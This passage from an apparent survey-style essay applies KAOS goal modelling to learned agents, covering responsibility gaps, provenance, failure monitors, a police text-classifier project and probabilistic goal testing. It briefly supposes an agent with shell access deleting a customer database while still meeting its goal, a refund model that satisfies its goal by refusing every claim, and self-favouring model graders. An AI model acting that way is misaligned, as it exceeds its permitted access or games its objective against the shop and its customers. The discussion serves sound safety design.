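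The rules find gaps in what the analyst has written down, but they cannot show that anybody deserves trust. They also treat trust as all or nothing and pass it along chains. If Paul trusts Sam and Sam trusts a contractor, Paul counts as trusting the contractor, even if he has never heard of them. That assumption is generous even for people, and it is riskier for software agents that can hand work to other agents.

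### Responsibility without a promise

Carol might also object that she never agreed to provide the data. In *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, Chopra and Singh (2012) make a general objection of this kind to KAOS. They argue that a KAOS responsibility is "simply an operational constraint" that a designer builds into an agent, rather than a relation between two parties, so it doesn't specify to whom the agent is responsible. They also object that KAOS has one goal tree for the whole system, in which no branch belongs to a particular stakeholder.

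They are thinking of systems such as American health care, in which hospitals, insurers, doctors and patients join and leave as they like and pursue goals that often conflict. No designer can assign a goal to an independent hospital. What the parties can do is make commitments to each other, which Chopra and Singh write as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. Suppose a doctor, Alessia, sends a patient, Bianca, a message offering appointments at 14:00 and 16:00. Alessia is then committed to confirming whichever time Bianca commits to attending. When Bianca chooses 14:00, she commits to turning up, and when Alessia confirms, she commits to turning up too. Each is free to stay away, but the other then has a legitimate complaint, and both can point to the message that created the commitment.

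In KAOS, an analyst could write "the patient arrives on time" as an expectation and rely on it to prove that the clinic runs smoothly. But a patient who never accepted an appointment breaks no promise by staying at home. The i* method has a similar weakness, because a meeting's initiator can depend on a participant who never agreed to come.

A KAOS user could reply that the objection fits requirements better than expectations, because programmers design requirements into software but nobody designs expectations into people. The user could add that Bianca might not get the treatment she needs even if she and Alessia keep all their commitments, because they may have committed to the wrong things. A KAOS proof would expose that mistake.

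This is a good defence of the proof, but it means accepting that the record is incomplete. An analyst could complete it by attaching a commitment to each expectation on an independent party, listing the debtor, the creditor and the message or contract that created the commitment. An expectation without a commitment would then be easy to identify as only a hope. Inside a single organisation, where an employment contract covers most of the expectations on staff, the extra entries may not be worth the effort. Chopra and Singh accept that KAOS suits the design of technical systems in cooperative settings.

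They are stricter about who can be a debtor, holding that only people and organisations are accountable, since a patient can sue a surgeon or a hospital but not an operating table. KAOS can assign a responsibility to a program, but by this standard the shop is the debtor in the commitment to a customer waiting for a refund, even if a language model wrote the message that created the commitment.

### The responsibility gap

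It may still be unfair to blame the shop, or anyone in it, for what the model does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines sometimes do harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. Matthias uses "responsibility" to mean moral blame and legal liability, so the gap is in accountability, not in the KAOS duty.

With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for what happens as long as the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. The argument behind the example has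 six premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they controlled, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. Programmers lose control over what a machine learns, because they do not write its rules and cannot check them for errors.
3. The machine's surroundings shape its behaviour, and the manufacturer cannot predict everyone and everything it will encounter.
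4. Machines that adapt to changing conditions have to learn while they work. They learn by trial and error, so errors are unavoidable.
5. People often cannot supervise the machine, because they know less than it does, react too slowly or cost too much. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist would be pointless if a pathologist had to check every result.
6. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

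Matthias concludes that for a growing number of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take the blame. He argues that good statistics do not help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will avoid mistakes.

The fourth premise does not apply to a language model whose connections stay fixed after release. The second premise and much of the third still apply, since the model will receive requests that nobody tested it on.

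*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) reviews the main replies. One is that the gap is older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm through many small contributions, none bad enough to blame anyone for, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. This reply means that making the software more predictable would not be enough to close the gap, though it does not refute the argument.

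Another reply, from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, is that some gaps are acceptable. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone involved took reasonable care, and society accepts this without looking for a culprit. Society could accept failures of learning machines in the same way if their builders kept the failure rate as low as technically feasible and limited both the risk to each person and the total risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but they object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people disagree about what it means for AI. They also worry about letting experts set the acceptable failure rate, because experts may sincerely conclude that they did all anyone could expect of them.

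Lawmakers can also provide for victims to be compensated without anyone being found at fault. This settles who pays, but a rich company may treat the payments as a cost of business, and the victim may still want to know who did wrong.

The strongest reply to the argument is that people control the decision to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. The manager did not control the car when it crashed, but did control whether it was on the road. Matthias partly anticipates this reply, conceding in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. In a goal model, the corresponding decision is to assign the goal to the learned agent rather than to another candidate. That choice was under human control even if the agent's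 later behaviour was not.

This reply has limits. A manager who knowingly accepts that the agent will get 3% of cases wrong should answer for accepting that rate, but it is less clear that the manager deserves blame for each error. The reply also works only if the manager knew or should have known of the risk, which is hard to establish afterwards without a record. It does not justify blaming a supervisor who had no real chance to intervene.

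### Tracing a failure to the parties behind it

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose that AI agent systems keep such a record as they run. Provenance here means evidence of which component did what, who supplied it and what the supplier could have foreseen. They want this evidence to be detailed enough to measure each party's contribution to a failure, trace that contribution to particular steps, and stop the agent before it does something irreversible.

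The record starts with a list that links each party to the models, tools and other components it built or maintains. The contribution of party p to a harm ω, in a run τ of the system, is then

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. If the probability of harm was 0.9 in the actual run and would have been 0.5 without the tool developer's mistake, the developer's contribution κ is 0.4. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as those that set standards or certify systems, so that the shares add up to 1.

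The formula does not settle how much responsibility institutions should bear, so somebody still has to decide. Suppose the tool developer's contribution is 0.4 and the platform operator's is 0.2, and both could have foreseen the harm. The developer's share must be twice the operator's. Shares of 0.6 and 0.3 satisfy this, leaving 0.1 for institutions, but so do shares of 0.4 and 0.2, leaving 0.4. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, as in the case of the lift, the institutions bear all of the responsibility, even though it is not obvious that anyone in them did anything wrong.

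The formula also works poorly when two mistakes would each have been enough to cause the harm. Removing either one would not prevent the harm, because the other remains, so κ is zero for both parties and neither gets a share.

Nobody can observe κ directly, and Hu and colleagues call it a theoretical anchor. Their preliminary experiments test an easier problem, predicting from the first part of an agent's run whether the run is likely to fail. On four collections of agent tasks, including WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the trained monitors did much better than chance and better than a language model with no special training. In one WebArena pattern, the agent typed a misdirected search query, typically about a quarter of the way through the run, and the estimated risk of failure was 0.51. In another, the agent left for an outside search engine, and the estimated risk was 0.43.

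Hu and colleagues attribute the first pattern to the tool's developer, for not specifying where the tool should search, and the second to the platform's operator, for not restricting where the agent could go. These attributions are plausible, but they are the researchers' judgements. The monitor estimated how likely the run was to fail, but did not test what would have happened if the developer or operator had acted differently.

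Detailed records also cost money, which could favour large companies. Hu and colleagues answer that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the cost of records would. The cheapest part of their proposal is the list of parties and components. A team can write this list before anything goes wrong, and it is useful even without the formula. A goal model already names the agent for each leaf goal, so the team only needs to add who supplied that agent, who maintains it and who approved the assignment.

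## What changes when the responsible agent is a learned system

A shop wants to pay refund claims within a day if the goods were returned within 30 days, and to pay no other claims. The agent responsible for this goal could be a short program that compares dates, or a language model that reads the customer's messages and looks up the order. Both pass the realizability test if they can read the returns record and trigger a payment. An agent with the same access that paid claims at random would also pass, because the five conditions that make a goal unrealizable concern only the goal and the variables that the agent monitors and controls.

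### From a possible behaviour to an actual one

Letier and van Lamsweerde's realizability test shows only that a suitable behaviour exists. That is enough for a written program, because a programmer can implement the behaviour. A reviewer can then read the program and look for a run that would break the responsibility rule, RUN(ag) ⊆ HIST(G).

Training fixes a language model's transition system before the shop considers the model for the job, so the shop can't choose that system. Under the definition, the model's instructions are one more variable that it monitors, so rewriting them changes an input but not the relation between inputs and actions. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the shop's own examples, does change that relation, but nobody writes or reads the new relation.

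Assigning a goal to a learned agent therefore requires showing both that the goal is realizable with the agent's interface and that the agent's actual runs stay within the histories the goal allows. If a goal is realizable, engineers can ordinarily write a program whose runs satisfy it. For a learned agent, showing that the runs satisfy the goal requires evidence of that particular agent's competence and compliance. This argument is based on the definitions, not on an experiment. It also applies to pilots and ambulance crews, whose habits also predate the assignment, but their goals are expectations, which nobody claims the software guarantees.

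The realizability test is still necessary, and skipping it is riskier with a learned agent. A programmer who has to compare two dates but can read only one will notice the problem, because they can't write the program. A language model in the same position still produces an answer. It might infer from the customer's wording whether the goods came back on time, and be right often enough that nobody realises it didn't have the second date.

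A learned agent can also meet its goal by doing less than the shop intended, because an agent's behaviour may be stricter than its goal requires. If the goal is only that the shop never pays an invalid claim, a model that rejects every claim meets it. A sensible programmer would not write that program, but training could produce something close to it if it penalised wrong payments much more than wrong refusals.

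### Observation that depends on the input

In KAOS, an agent either monitors a variable or does not, but whether a learned agent does so can change from one input to the next. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated car in which a trained model detects pedestrians in camera images and a programmed controller brakes when the model reports one. The paper's KAOS model makes the perception component responsible for always detecting a pedestrian crossing and the braking component responsible for stopping, and it relies on the crossing being visible.

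They then varied the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and the weather. The car sometimes failed to brake for children who looked small in the image, for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. The interface was the same each time, since the camera always delivered an image, but whether the car could in effect observe the pedestrian depended on the pedestrian and the conditions.

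An engineer who knows how a wheel sensor works can predict that it will give no pulse when the wheel slides, but an engineer who knows how a neural network works cannot predict from this that it will miss people who cross from left to right. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore searched for failures. They wrote a grammar of possible actors, surroundings and behaviours, and used an evolutionary algorithm to combine these into scenarios for a driving simulator. They counted a failure against the car only if the car was supposed to handle the scenario.

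For each failure, the team can change the software, for instance with new training data or a different detection threshold. It can also make the requirement more precise or limit the conditions in which the car will operate. Stating a limit takes the least effort and is the easiest repair to abuse. A team could restore its proof by declaring that heavy rain is outside the car's domain, but cars will still encounter heavy rain unless some agent is responsible for keeping them off the road when it falls. The search by Bennaceur and colleagues covers only what the grammar describes, so they do not claim that it finds every failure.

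### Assigning goals in a police system

The most detailed account of KAOS with learned agents comes from a British law enforcement agency. *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (Alrajeh, Nowack et al., 2026) describes a project that began in late 2020 to help investigators identify and prioritise suspects in cases of online sexual offending against children. The software reads text such as chat logs and forum posts and flags features that matter to an investigation.

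The researchers interviewed 11 investigators and derived 557 distinct goals, 499 of them functional. Of the functional goals, 203 turned out to be assumptions about the environment. The team discussed the other 296 further and kept 30 for the prototype. Meanwhile, psychologists and linguists labelled the text of 339 cases, marking almost 89,000 passages with behavioural codes and about 111,000 with linguistic ones.

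The team could give a learned agent only goals for which labels existed. Investigators did not all mean the same thing by "high harm", for example, and chat logs have no variable for it. The team had to connect such terms to features that experts could recognise in text and label consistently. It gave investigators or ordinary software the goals that depended on information missing from the text or needed great precision, such as legal thresholds.

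Of the 30 leaf goals, 15 went to learned agents, 13 to ordinary software and two to investigators. Alrajeh and colleagues call monitorability "conditional" in this setting because the text may not show the feature clearly enough, and the model may fail to recognise it even when the text does.

They also treated every assignment as provisional. The prototype included 15 BERT models, small language models fine-tuned to classify text, and 10 programs that learn explicit logical rules from examples. The table shows the researchers' published results for three features. Precision is the share of the agent's flagged passages that contain the feature, and recall is the share of passages containing the feature that are flagged.

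| Labelled examples | BERT precision | BERT recall | Rule learner precision | Rule learner recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 957 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 664 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 72 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

BERT did better than the rule learner on features with many examples but worse on the one with only 72, although results from so few examples are uncertain. The realizability test could not have distinguished between them, because both read the same text and give the same kind of answer. Alrajeh and colleagues suggest a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.85 as an example of a performance guarantee. By that standard, BERT would qualify for the feature with 957 examples, the rule learner for the one with 72, and neither for the one with 664. When performance was too low, the team changed the data, the goal or the agent.

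None of the assignments in the table satisfies the responsibility rule as written, because the rule requires the agent to succeed on every run. An agent with a recall of 0.94 misses six in every hundred passages that contain the feature. Even a perfect score on the test examples would not satisfy the rule, since it doesn't guarantee that the agent will get the next passage right. Replacing "every run" with "most runs" makes the assignments possible, but it weakens the proof of the parent goal, because an analyst can't conclude that the goal always holds from a premise that holds 94% of the time.

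The team also found that goals can be refined too far. In ordinary KAOS, splitting a goal into smaller ones often lets some agent achieve it. In this project, however, very narrow goals had too few labelled examples to train a reliable model. Very broad goals mixed so many kinds of text that models learned poorly and investigators found the results hard to trust. The right size for a leaf goal therefore depended partly on the data. The team drew up 636 behavioural codes but linked only 106 of them to the objects in its goal model.

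Alrajeh and colleagues propose extending KAOS with a record of datasets and labels, and with a notion of "data realizability", meaning whether the available data make it feasible to give a goal to a learned agent. This is a useful addition, but it differs from ordinary realizability, which an analyst can establish by examining the goal and the interface. To establish that it can train a good enough agent from its data, a team usually has to train one and measure its performance. Keeping the two separate is helpful because more data will not help a model that never receives the text it needs.

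A shortage of training labels also matters less than it did for these classifiers. A current general-purpose language model can attempt such a task from a written description, so it might be a candidate for a goal that has no labelled examples. The team would still need labels to measure how well the model performed.

The design relies heavily on investigators, although they were assigned only two of the 30 leaf goals. They must treat every prediction as advice, check it, sign off before anyone acts on it, and report results that seem biased. Alrajeh and colleagues model the checking and sign-off as assumptions about the human investigator, which makes them expectations, but do not report how reliably investigators met them. The study describes one prototype and includes no comparison project that did not use KAOS. It measures how well some of the models recognise features in text, but not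 whether investigators who use the system identify suspects better or sooner.

### More controls than the goal needs

The pump controller in the mine controls one switch. A language model with access to a shell, which lets it run commands on a computer, controls every file and program that its account can access. A model with an email account controls the emails it sends to customers and suppliers in the company's name.

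The realizability test does not detect this excess because its interface conditions check for missing variables, and extra access can only make a goal easier to realize. The responsibility rule does not detect it either, because HIST(G) restricts only the variables that the goal mentions. For example, a model that pays every valid refund and also deletes the customer database stays within HIST(G). Written programs usually leave such variables alone because they act only on what their code refers to, but a learned agent with a shell has no comparable limit.

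One remedy is to add goals about what must never happen, which KAOS calls Avoid goals. Van Lamsweerde uses them for a train that must not enter a closed gate. They work well when the dangers are few and easy to name, but nobody could list everything that a model with a shell should not do. The other remedy is to shrink the interface. The shop can replace the shell with a single-purpose tool, such as one that pays a refund on a named order up to a fixed limit. The list of controlled variables is then short again, and a written program enforces it. This gives up flexibility, which is often the reason for using a language model.

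Shared variables cause a different problem. Suppose two models and a member of staff can all edit the same customer record. None of them can guarantee that the record is accurate, because either of the others could overwrite it. KAOS allows each variable only one controller, so the analyst would have to split the record. Each editor could write to a separate draft, and a program could combine the drafts. That program must also be assigned a goal, and somebody has to decide which draft takes precedence when they conflict. A bank balance is harder to split because there is only one, but one agent can have sole control of it while the others send it requests.

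A supplier can also replace the model. Since an agent in KAOS is a role, "refund model" remains the same agent in the diagram when a new version arrives. The interface has not changed, so the goal is still realizable. But the new version has a different transition system, and the shop's test results come from the old one. A railway checks a new driver's qualifications before the driver takes over, but a shop may not notice that its supplier has changed the model. Retraining has the same effect, and the team in the police project retrained models using investigators' feedback. An analyst can record the exact version next to each goal and treat any change as a new assignment that needs new tests. If the supplier does not announce changes, the shop has to repeat its tests periodically.

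### Requirement or expectation

Under the KAOS definition, leaf goals assigned to a model are requirements if a team trains the model and ships it in its product, because the model is then part of the software being built. Alrajeh and colleagues apply the definition this way, and Bennaceur and colleagues similarly count the choice of training data and the model's configuration as part of the specification.

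A practical argument also supports this answer. The team can retrain, replace or remove the model, but it can't do that with the weather or a customer. Calling the model's goals expectations would give the team an easy excuse. It could move everything difficult into the expectations and deliver software that met all its requirements while the shop paid the wrong people.

The case for calling them expectations is that nobody writes a language model's behaviour as a program. Developers give the model instructions, train it and test it, much as an airline does with a pilot. A requirement, by contrast, can support a proof because a programmer can write software that makes it true. Chopra and Singh describe KAOS agent specifications, together with their assigned goals, as "essentially abstract programs". If the shop rents the model from a supplier, the model may be outside the software being built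 even by the ordinary definition.

Whether a learned system's goal is treated as a requirement or an expectation affects the rest of the goal model. If it is an ordinary requirement, other components can rely on the system's answer, and the team treats a wrong answer as a defect to repair. If it is an expectation, the analyst has to plan for the system failing to meet it by asking what could go wrong, what the surrounding software would do, and whether another agent should have the goal.

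The two parts of the definition, that something is inside the software and that programmers can enforce it, went together as long as programmers wrote all the software. A learned agent can be inside the software without programmers being able to enforce what it does, so it makes sense to record both parts. Goals assigned to the team's own model can still be classed as requirements, which makes the team responsible for repairs, but in the proof they are treated as no more certain than expectations.

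In practice, this means assigning some goals to conventional software that can meet them whatever the model does. For the shop, the model might decide whether a claim is valid, while a payment program refuses to pay more than £50 without a staff member's approval and never pays twice on the same order. If the model wrongly accepts a claim, the shop loses at most £50 on that order unless a staff member also makes a mistake. The shop could still lose a lot if the model wrongly accepted thousands of claims, so it might also want a daily limit.

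*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey published in November, describes goal refinement and responsibility assignment as ways to turn an organisation's aims into "inspectable requirements". These cover which responsibilities an agent may take on, what evidence it must keep and when a person should intervene. People can inspect the written requirements, but not the behaviour of the model that is supposed to meet them. Ordinary code can still enforce some of the requirements, for example by logging every action and holding a payment until a person approves it.

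### Whether goal methods assume consistent agents

A more sweeping objection is that goal methods don't suit language models at all. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *4D-ARE*, write that KAOS, i* and Tropos "were designed for deterministic software agents" and assume that agents behave consistently, while language models are probabilistic. They add that these methods treat obstacles as exceptions, whereas language models need prohibitions as primary constraints. They also argue that the methods produce specifications for code rather than prompts.

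The claim about consistency does not fit how KAOS treats people. Van Lamsweerde and Letier begin their work on obstacles by observing that early goals are usually too ideal, and that humans, devices and software will sometimes behave unexpectedly and break them. Their examples include the assumption that a journal's reviewers are reliable and the goal that every review comes back within four weeks. People may also fail to read their email, or request a resource and then change their minds.

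They also give a procedure for finding such failures. Take a goal of the form

C ⇒ ◊ T

where C means that somebody has been invited to a meeting, knows about it and is free to come, and T means that the person attends. The goal fails if

◊ (C ∧ □ ¬T)

which says that at some point C holds and from then on the person never attends (□ means "always from now on"). The analyst then looks for something that must be true for the person to attend, such as having the right date in mind. Call it N. Since T ⇒ N, the goal also fails if

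◊ (C ∧ □ ¬N)

In this obstacle, the person is free and willing but has the wrong date in mind throughout. The analyst finds other obstacles by repeating the step with other necessary conditions, and can then weaken the goal, add goals or give the goal to a different agent.

The procedure also works for the refund model. The model needs an accurate record of the order to decide a claim correctly, so one obstacle is an out-of-date record, which van Lamsweerde and Letier list among the causes of an agent's wrong beliefs. Van Lamsweerde also reports an older KAOS rule of thumb against giving a goal to an agent that wishes for other goals that conflict with it. Analysts need this rule because they can't take every agent's cooperation for granted.

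The formal definition of an agent allows inconsistent behavior. The "next state" relation may contain several options, so an agent can respond differently to the same input on different days. The responsibility rule requires only that the goal allow every response. KAOS also has Avoid goals, so an analyst can make a prohibition as prominent as any other goal, but an agent with shell access can do more things that need prohibiting than anyone could list.

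Yu and Zhao's own example instead shows what KAOS would call a goal missing from the model. They built an agent to help bank managers review staff performance. When a regional manager asked why the Eastern region had reached only 80% of its target, the agent listed figures for customer visits and product sales and said the team should improve them, but the manager wanted to know the cause. Yu and Zhao accept the blame because they had never specified what the agent should reason about. Asking managers why they wanted the figures might have revealed the missing goal. Yu and Zhao's alternative method has had one pilot at a bank, and they present their observations from it as hypotheses.

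A narrower form of the objection is stronger. The rule for responsibility is still all or nothing, and the obstacle procedure finds ways for an agent to fail without estimating how often each will happen. The procedure also depends on someone knowing what the agent needs to succeed. That knowledge is much scarcer for learned agents than for people, whose mistakes, such as forgetting a date or misreading an email, are familiar to everyone. An analyst working through the braking example on paper would probably have thought of fog and darkness, but would have had no reason to suspect that the direction a pedestrian was walking could matter.

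## Measuring how often a learned agent meets its goal

Government standards of 1992 required London ambulances to arrive within 14 minutes in 95% of cases and within 8 minutes in 50%. The KAOS goal that an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes of every urgent call is stricter, and no real service could meet it. Replacing "every" with a percentage makes the goal achievable, but the analyst then has to work out what percentage each agent must reach and how to tell whether it does.

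### Putting a probability on a goal

*Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) introduced the first full method in KAOS for measuring how often a goal is met. The method attaches quality variables and objective functions to a goal. A quality variable is something measurable that differs from case to case, such as the time between the first report of an incident and the arrival of the first ambulance. An objective function is a figure calculated from quality variables, with a target value. For example, one objective function is the probability that the first ambulance arrives within 14 minutes of the first report, and its target is 95%.

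In a temporal logic with probabilities, a goal to achieve something then has the form

C ⇒ Pr≥p ◊≤d T

which means that whenever C holds, T follows within time d with a probability of at least p. The rest of the goal's definition stays as it was, so an analyst can refine the goals first and add the probabilities later.

Other methods already gave goals numerical scores, but Letier and van Lamsweerde object that nobody can say what it means for "fast intervention" to be satisfied to degree 0.7. Nobody can check that score once the system is running either, but anyone with the records can count how many ambulances arrived within 14 minutes.

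A probability also needs a defined set of cases. Letier and van Lamsweerde use a different set for each of the two ways a mine's water alarm can fail. The alarm is allowed to stay silent on at most 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when the water becomes critical, because a miner could be inside. It can sound without cause in at most 1 in 1,000 eight-hour shifts, because the mine loses a shift when there is a false alarm.

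The shop should measure the refund model with the same care. Suppose 90 of every 100 claims are valid. A model that pays every claim is right 90% of the time but never refuses an invalid one. The shop therefore needs one probability for paying valid claims and another for refusing invalid ones.

### From the leaf goals to the top

The analyst writes an equation for each refinement to work out how likely the parent goal is to be met, given the probabilities of the leaf goals. For the ambulances, the response time is the mobilisation time plus the expected driving time plus any delay on the road. Given a probability distribution for each part, mathematical software can calculate how often the total stays under 14 minutes.

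Letier and van Lamsweerde compared three designs in this way, using estimates that they describe as plausible but fictitious.

| Design | Arrival within 8 minutes | Arrival within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-based system | 30% | 84% |
| Computer takes calls and allocates ambulances | 47% | 93% |
| Computer also mobilises the crews | 52% | 95% |

Only the most automated design meets both targets. This assumes that the records wrongly show an ambulance as available 1% of the time and as unavailable 2% of the time, and that 1% of mobilisations fail. When Letier and van Lamsweerde raised these figures to 5%, 10% and 10%, the same design reached 45% and 90%, missing both targets. They trust such numbers to compare designs, but not to predict how well a design will perform.

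An analyst can also use the equations in reverse, fixing the targets at the top and calculating the highest error rates that the records can have. This is a better way to set a learned agent's threshold than picking a round number that sounds demanding, because the analyst can say which goal would fail if the agent missed it.

Another way to estimate a goal's probability is from its obstacles. Obstacle analysis originally identified only what could go wrong. *Obstacle Analysis in Requirements Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2025) is a retrospective on the technique, written 25 years after their main paper about it. The probabilistic version, which Antoine Cailliau developed with van Lamsweerde, also estimates how often things go wrong. It gives each goal a required probability, set by a standard or the stakeholders, and an estimated probability, calculated from the obstacles. The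 required probability minus the estimated one measures how far the design falls short. Ordinary KAOS goals are the special case in which the required probability is 1.

An example by van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, starts with the goal that a mobilised ambulance reaches the scene in time. The crew might get lost, which usually takes two things at once. The crew is in an unfamiliar area in 20% of cases, the satellite navigation is broken in 10%, and a crew with both problems gets lost 95% of the time:

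0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019

The ambulance could also get stuck in traffic (0.02) or break down (0.005). Any one of the three can make it late, with a probability of 0.99 if it is lost, 0.98 if it is stuck and 1 if it breaks down. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99) × (1 − 0.02 × 0.98) × (1 − 0.005 × 1) ≈ 0.043

so the crew's goal has an estimated probability of 0.957. Other leaf goals have their own obstacles. A fax to the ambulance station works in 90% of cases and a phone call in 95%. Since either is enough, the message gets through in 99.5% of cases if the two fail independently.

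Van Lamsweerde combines all the leaf goals and estimates that the ambulance service as a whole succeeds with probability 0.928, 0.022 below the required 0.95. None of the three road obstacles could cause the shortfall alone, but getting lost and getting stuck in traffic could together, so van Lamsweerde recommends resolving those two first.

Because an average can hide the cases that matter most, Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, defines a goal's probability by its worst case. If an alarm has a 10% chance of sounding in time from one state of the system, 20% from another and 30% from a third, the goal's probability is 10%, even if the system is rarely in the first state. For the refund model, this would mean reporting the figure for the kind of claim it handles worst, such as claims in a language few customers use.

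The definition can be too strict, since a single state in which the goal can never be met reduces the goal's score to zero. Cailliau advises weakening such goals. The definition also accounts only for differences that the analyst's model includes. If the model has no variable for the customer's language, the average will still hide poor results for one language.

### Five goals in a row

Suppose a parent goal depends on five leaf goals, each with a different agent, and every agent succeeds in 95% of cases. If their failures are independent, the parent goal holds with probability

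0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Nearly one case in four fails, although each agent seems reliable on its own. For the parent goal to be met in 95% of cases, each agent would need to succeed in about 99%.

Failures are often not independent. Suppose all five agents use the same network, which is down in 3% of cases and stops them all. Each agent still succeeds in 95% of cases overall, so it must succeed in 0.95/0.97, or about 97.9%, of the cases when the network is up. The parent goal now holds with probability

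0.97 × (0.95/0.97)⁵ ≈ 0.87

The shared cause has raised the figure, because failures affect fewer cases when they happen together than when they happen separately. The parent would reach 0.95 if the five agents always failed together, but only 0.75 if no two ever did. Assuming independence in a chain like this therefore overstates the result by at most about two percentage points.

With a backup, the shared cause does much more harm. If either of two agents is enough and each fails independently in 5% of cases, both fail in 0.25% of cases, or 1 in 400. If they share the same network, both fail in about 3%:

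0.03 + 0.97 × (1 − 0.95/0.97)² ≈ 0.030

That is twelve times as often, although neither agent has become less reliable.

Letier and van Lamsweerde found this kind of mistake in their own design for the mine. The same water sensor triggered both the pump and the alarm meant to warn miners if the pump failed, so when the sensor failed to detect high water, neither turned on. Their calculations require independent leaf variables, so they had to look for anything that two goals had in common, and they found the shared sensor.

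Cailliau gives a similar example, in which a valve and a pump motor that supply cooling water both stop working if the power fails. The thesis handles shared obstacles by listing every minimal combination of obstacles that would defeat the parent goal. A program then combines the lists so that the power failure counts only once.

An analyst can put a power failure in such a list because it has a name, but learned agents can share causes of failure that have no name. If one model decides refund claims and a second copy of it checks the decisions, both copies may misread the same message because they learned from the same data. The shop can still look for the effect by counting the test claims that both copies get wrong. Suppose each copy, working separately, gets 50 of 1,000 test claims wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about two or three claims. If both are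 wrong on 30, the second copy adds little protection.

The second copy may also be too lenient, because language models that grade work tend to favour their own output.

### How much a test can support

All these calculations need figures for the leaves. Cailliau takes them from past records, measurements or suppliers' specifications where possible, and otherwise from experts. The analyst must also choose how to combine experts' estimates. If one expert puts the chance of a cable failure at 0.3 and another at 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.20 and the geometric average is 0.17. The ordinary average stays consistent only when the analyst adds the probabilities of alternative causes, and the geometric average only when the analyst multiplies the probabilities of joint causes.

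Experts know how often cables fail. They have much less to go on with a new language model, so somebody has to test it. The simplest result to interpret is a test with no failures. If an agent's true failure rate is f, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

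(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the solution is close to f = 3/n. After 100 trials with no failures, the shop can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3%. The exact formula gives the number of trials without failures needed for each required probability.

| Required probability | Trials with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 |
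| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

The last row is the target for the mine's alarm. A single failure considerably raises the number of trials needed, for example from 59 to 93 when the required probability is 0.95. If the refund model makes 6 mistakes on 200 old claims, its measured success rate is 97%, but the upper bound on its failure rate is about 5.8%, so the result does not quite support a required probability of 0.95.

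Testing a chain of five agents as a whole can take fewer trials than testing each agent separately. Showing that each agent reaches 0.99 takes about 1,500 failure-free trials in total, while showing directly that the chain reaches 0.95 takes 59. The whole-chain test also includes any shared causes of failure that occur during it. But the team can't run it until every agent exists, and the results may not show which agent is close to failing.

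The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the agent will face. Three hundred rewordings of one claim are not 300 independent trials. A test set from the spring may contain none of the kinds of claim that arrive after Christmas. Trials of one version of the model also don't count toward the next.

Tests that search for failures don't measure how often failures occur. If an algorithm keeps the scenarios in which a car crashes and generates similar ones, the proportion of crashes will be much higher in the tests than on the road. This kind of search helps find obstacles, but the team needs a separate sample to estimate their probability.

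### Measuring while the system runs

An estimate can also go out of date after the system starts running. Cailliau describes a method for monitoring obstacles as they happen, using the example of a flood warning system. Dust in the air can interfere with the ultrasound sensor that measures the river's speed. The obstacle occurs when the air stays dusty for two seconds.

The system makes one observation a second, so it needs three dusty observations in a row to confirm the obstacle. It starts a small monitor at each observation. The monitor returns "true" after three dusty observations, "false" as soon as one is clear, and "inconclusive" until then. For each state in which monitors started, the system divides the number of "true" results by the total number of "true" and "false" results, and it takes the highest of these ratios as the probability of the obstacle. It then recalculates the probabilities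 of the goals above. If one falls below its required level, the system switches to an alternative that the designers prepared, such as measuring the river's speed with a camera.

The number of observations limits how quickly this can work. If the obstacle's probability is around 20%, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes

(1.96 / 0.01)² × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 6,146

observations, or an hour and 42 minutes at one per second. The system also has to forget old observations, because after thousands of them a recent change would hardly affect the ratio. Cailliau suggests keeping, for example, the last 100. By the same formula, however, 100 observations give a margin of about eight percentage points, so a system that reacts quickly will also react to chance.

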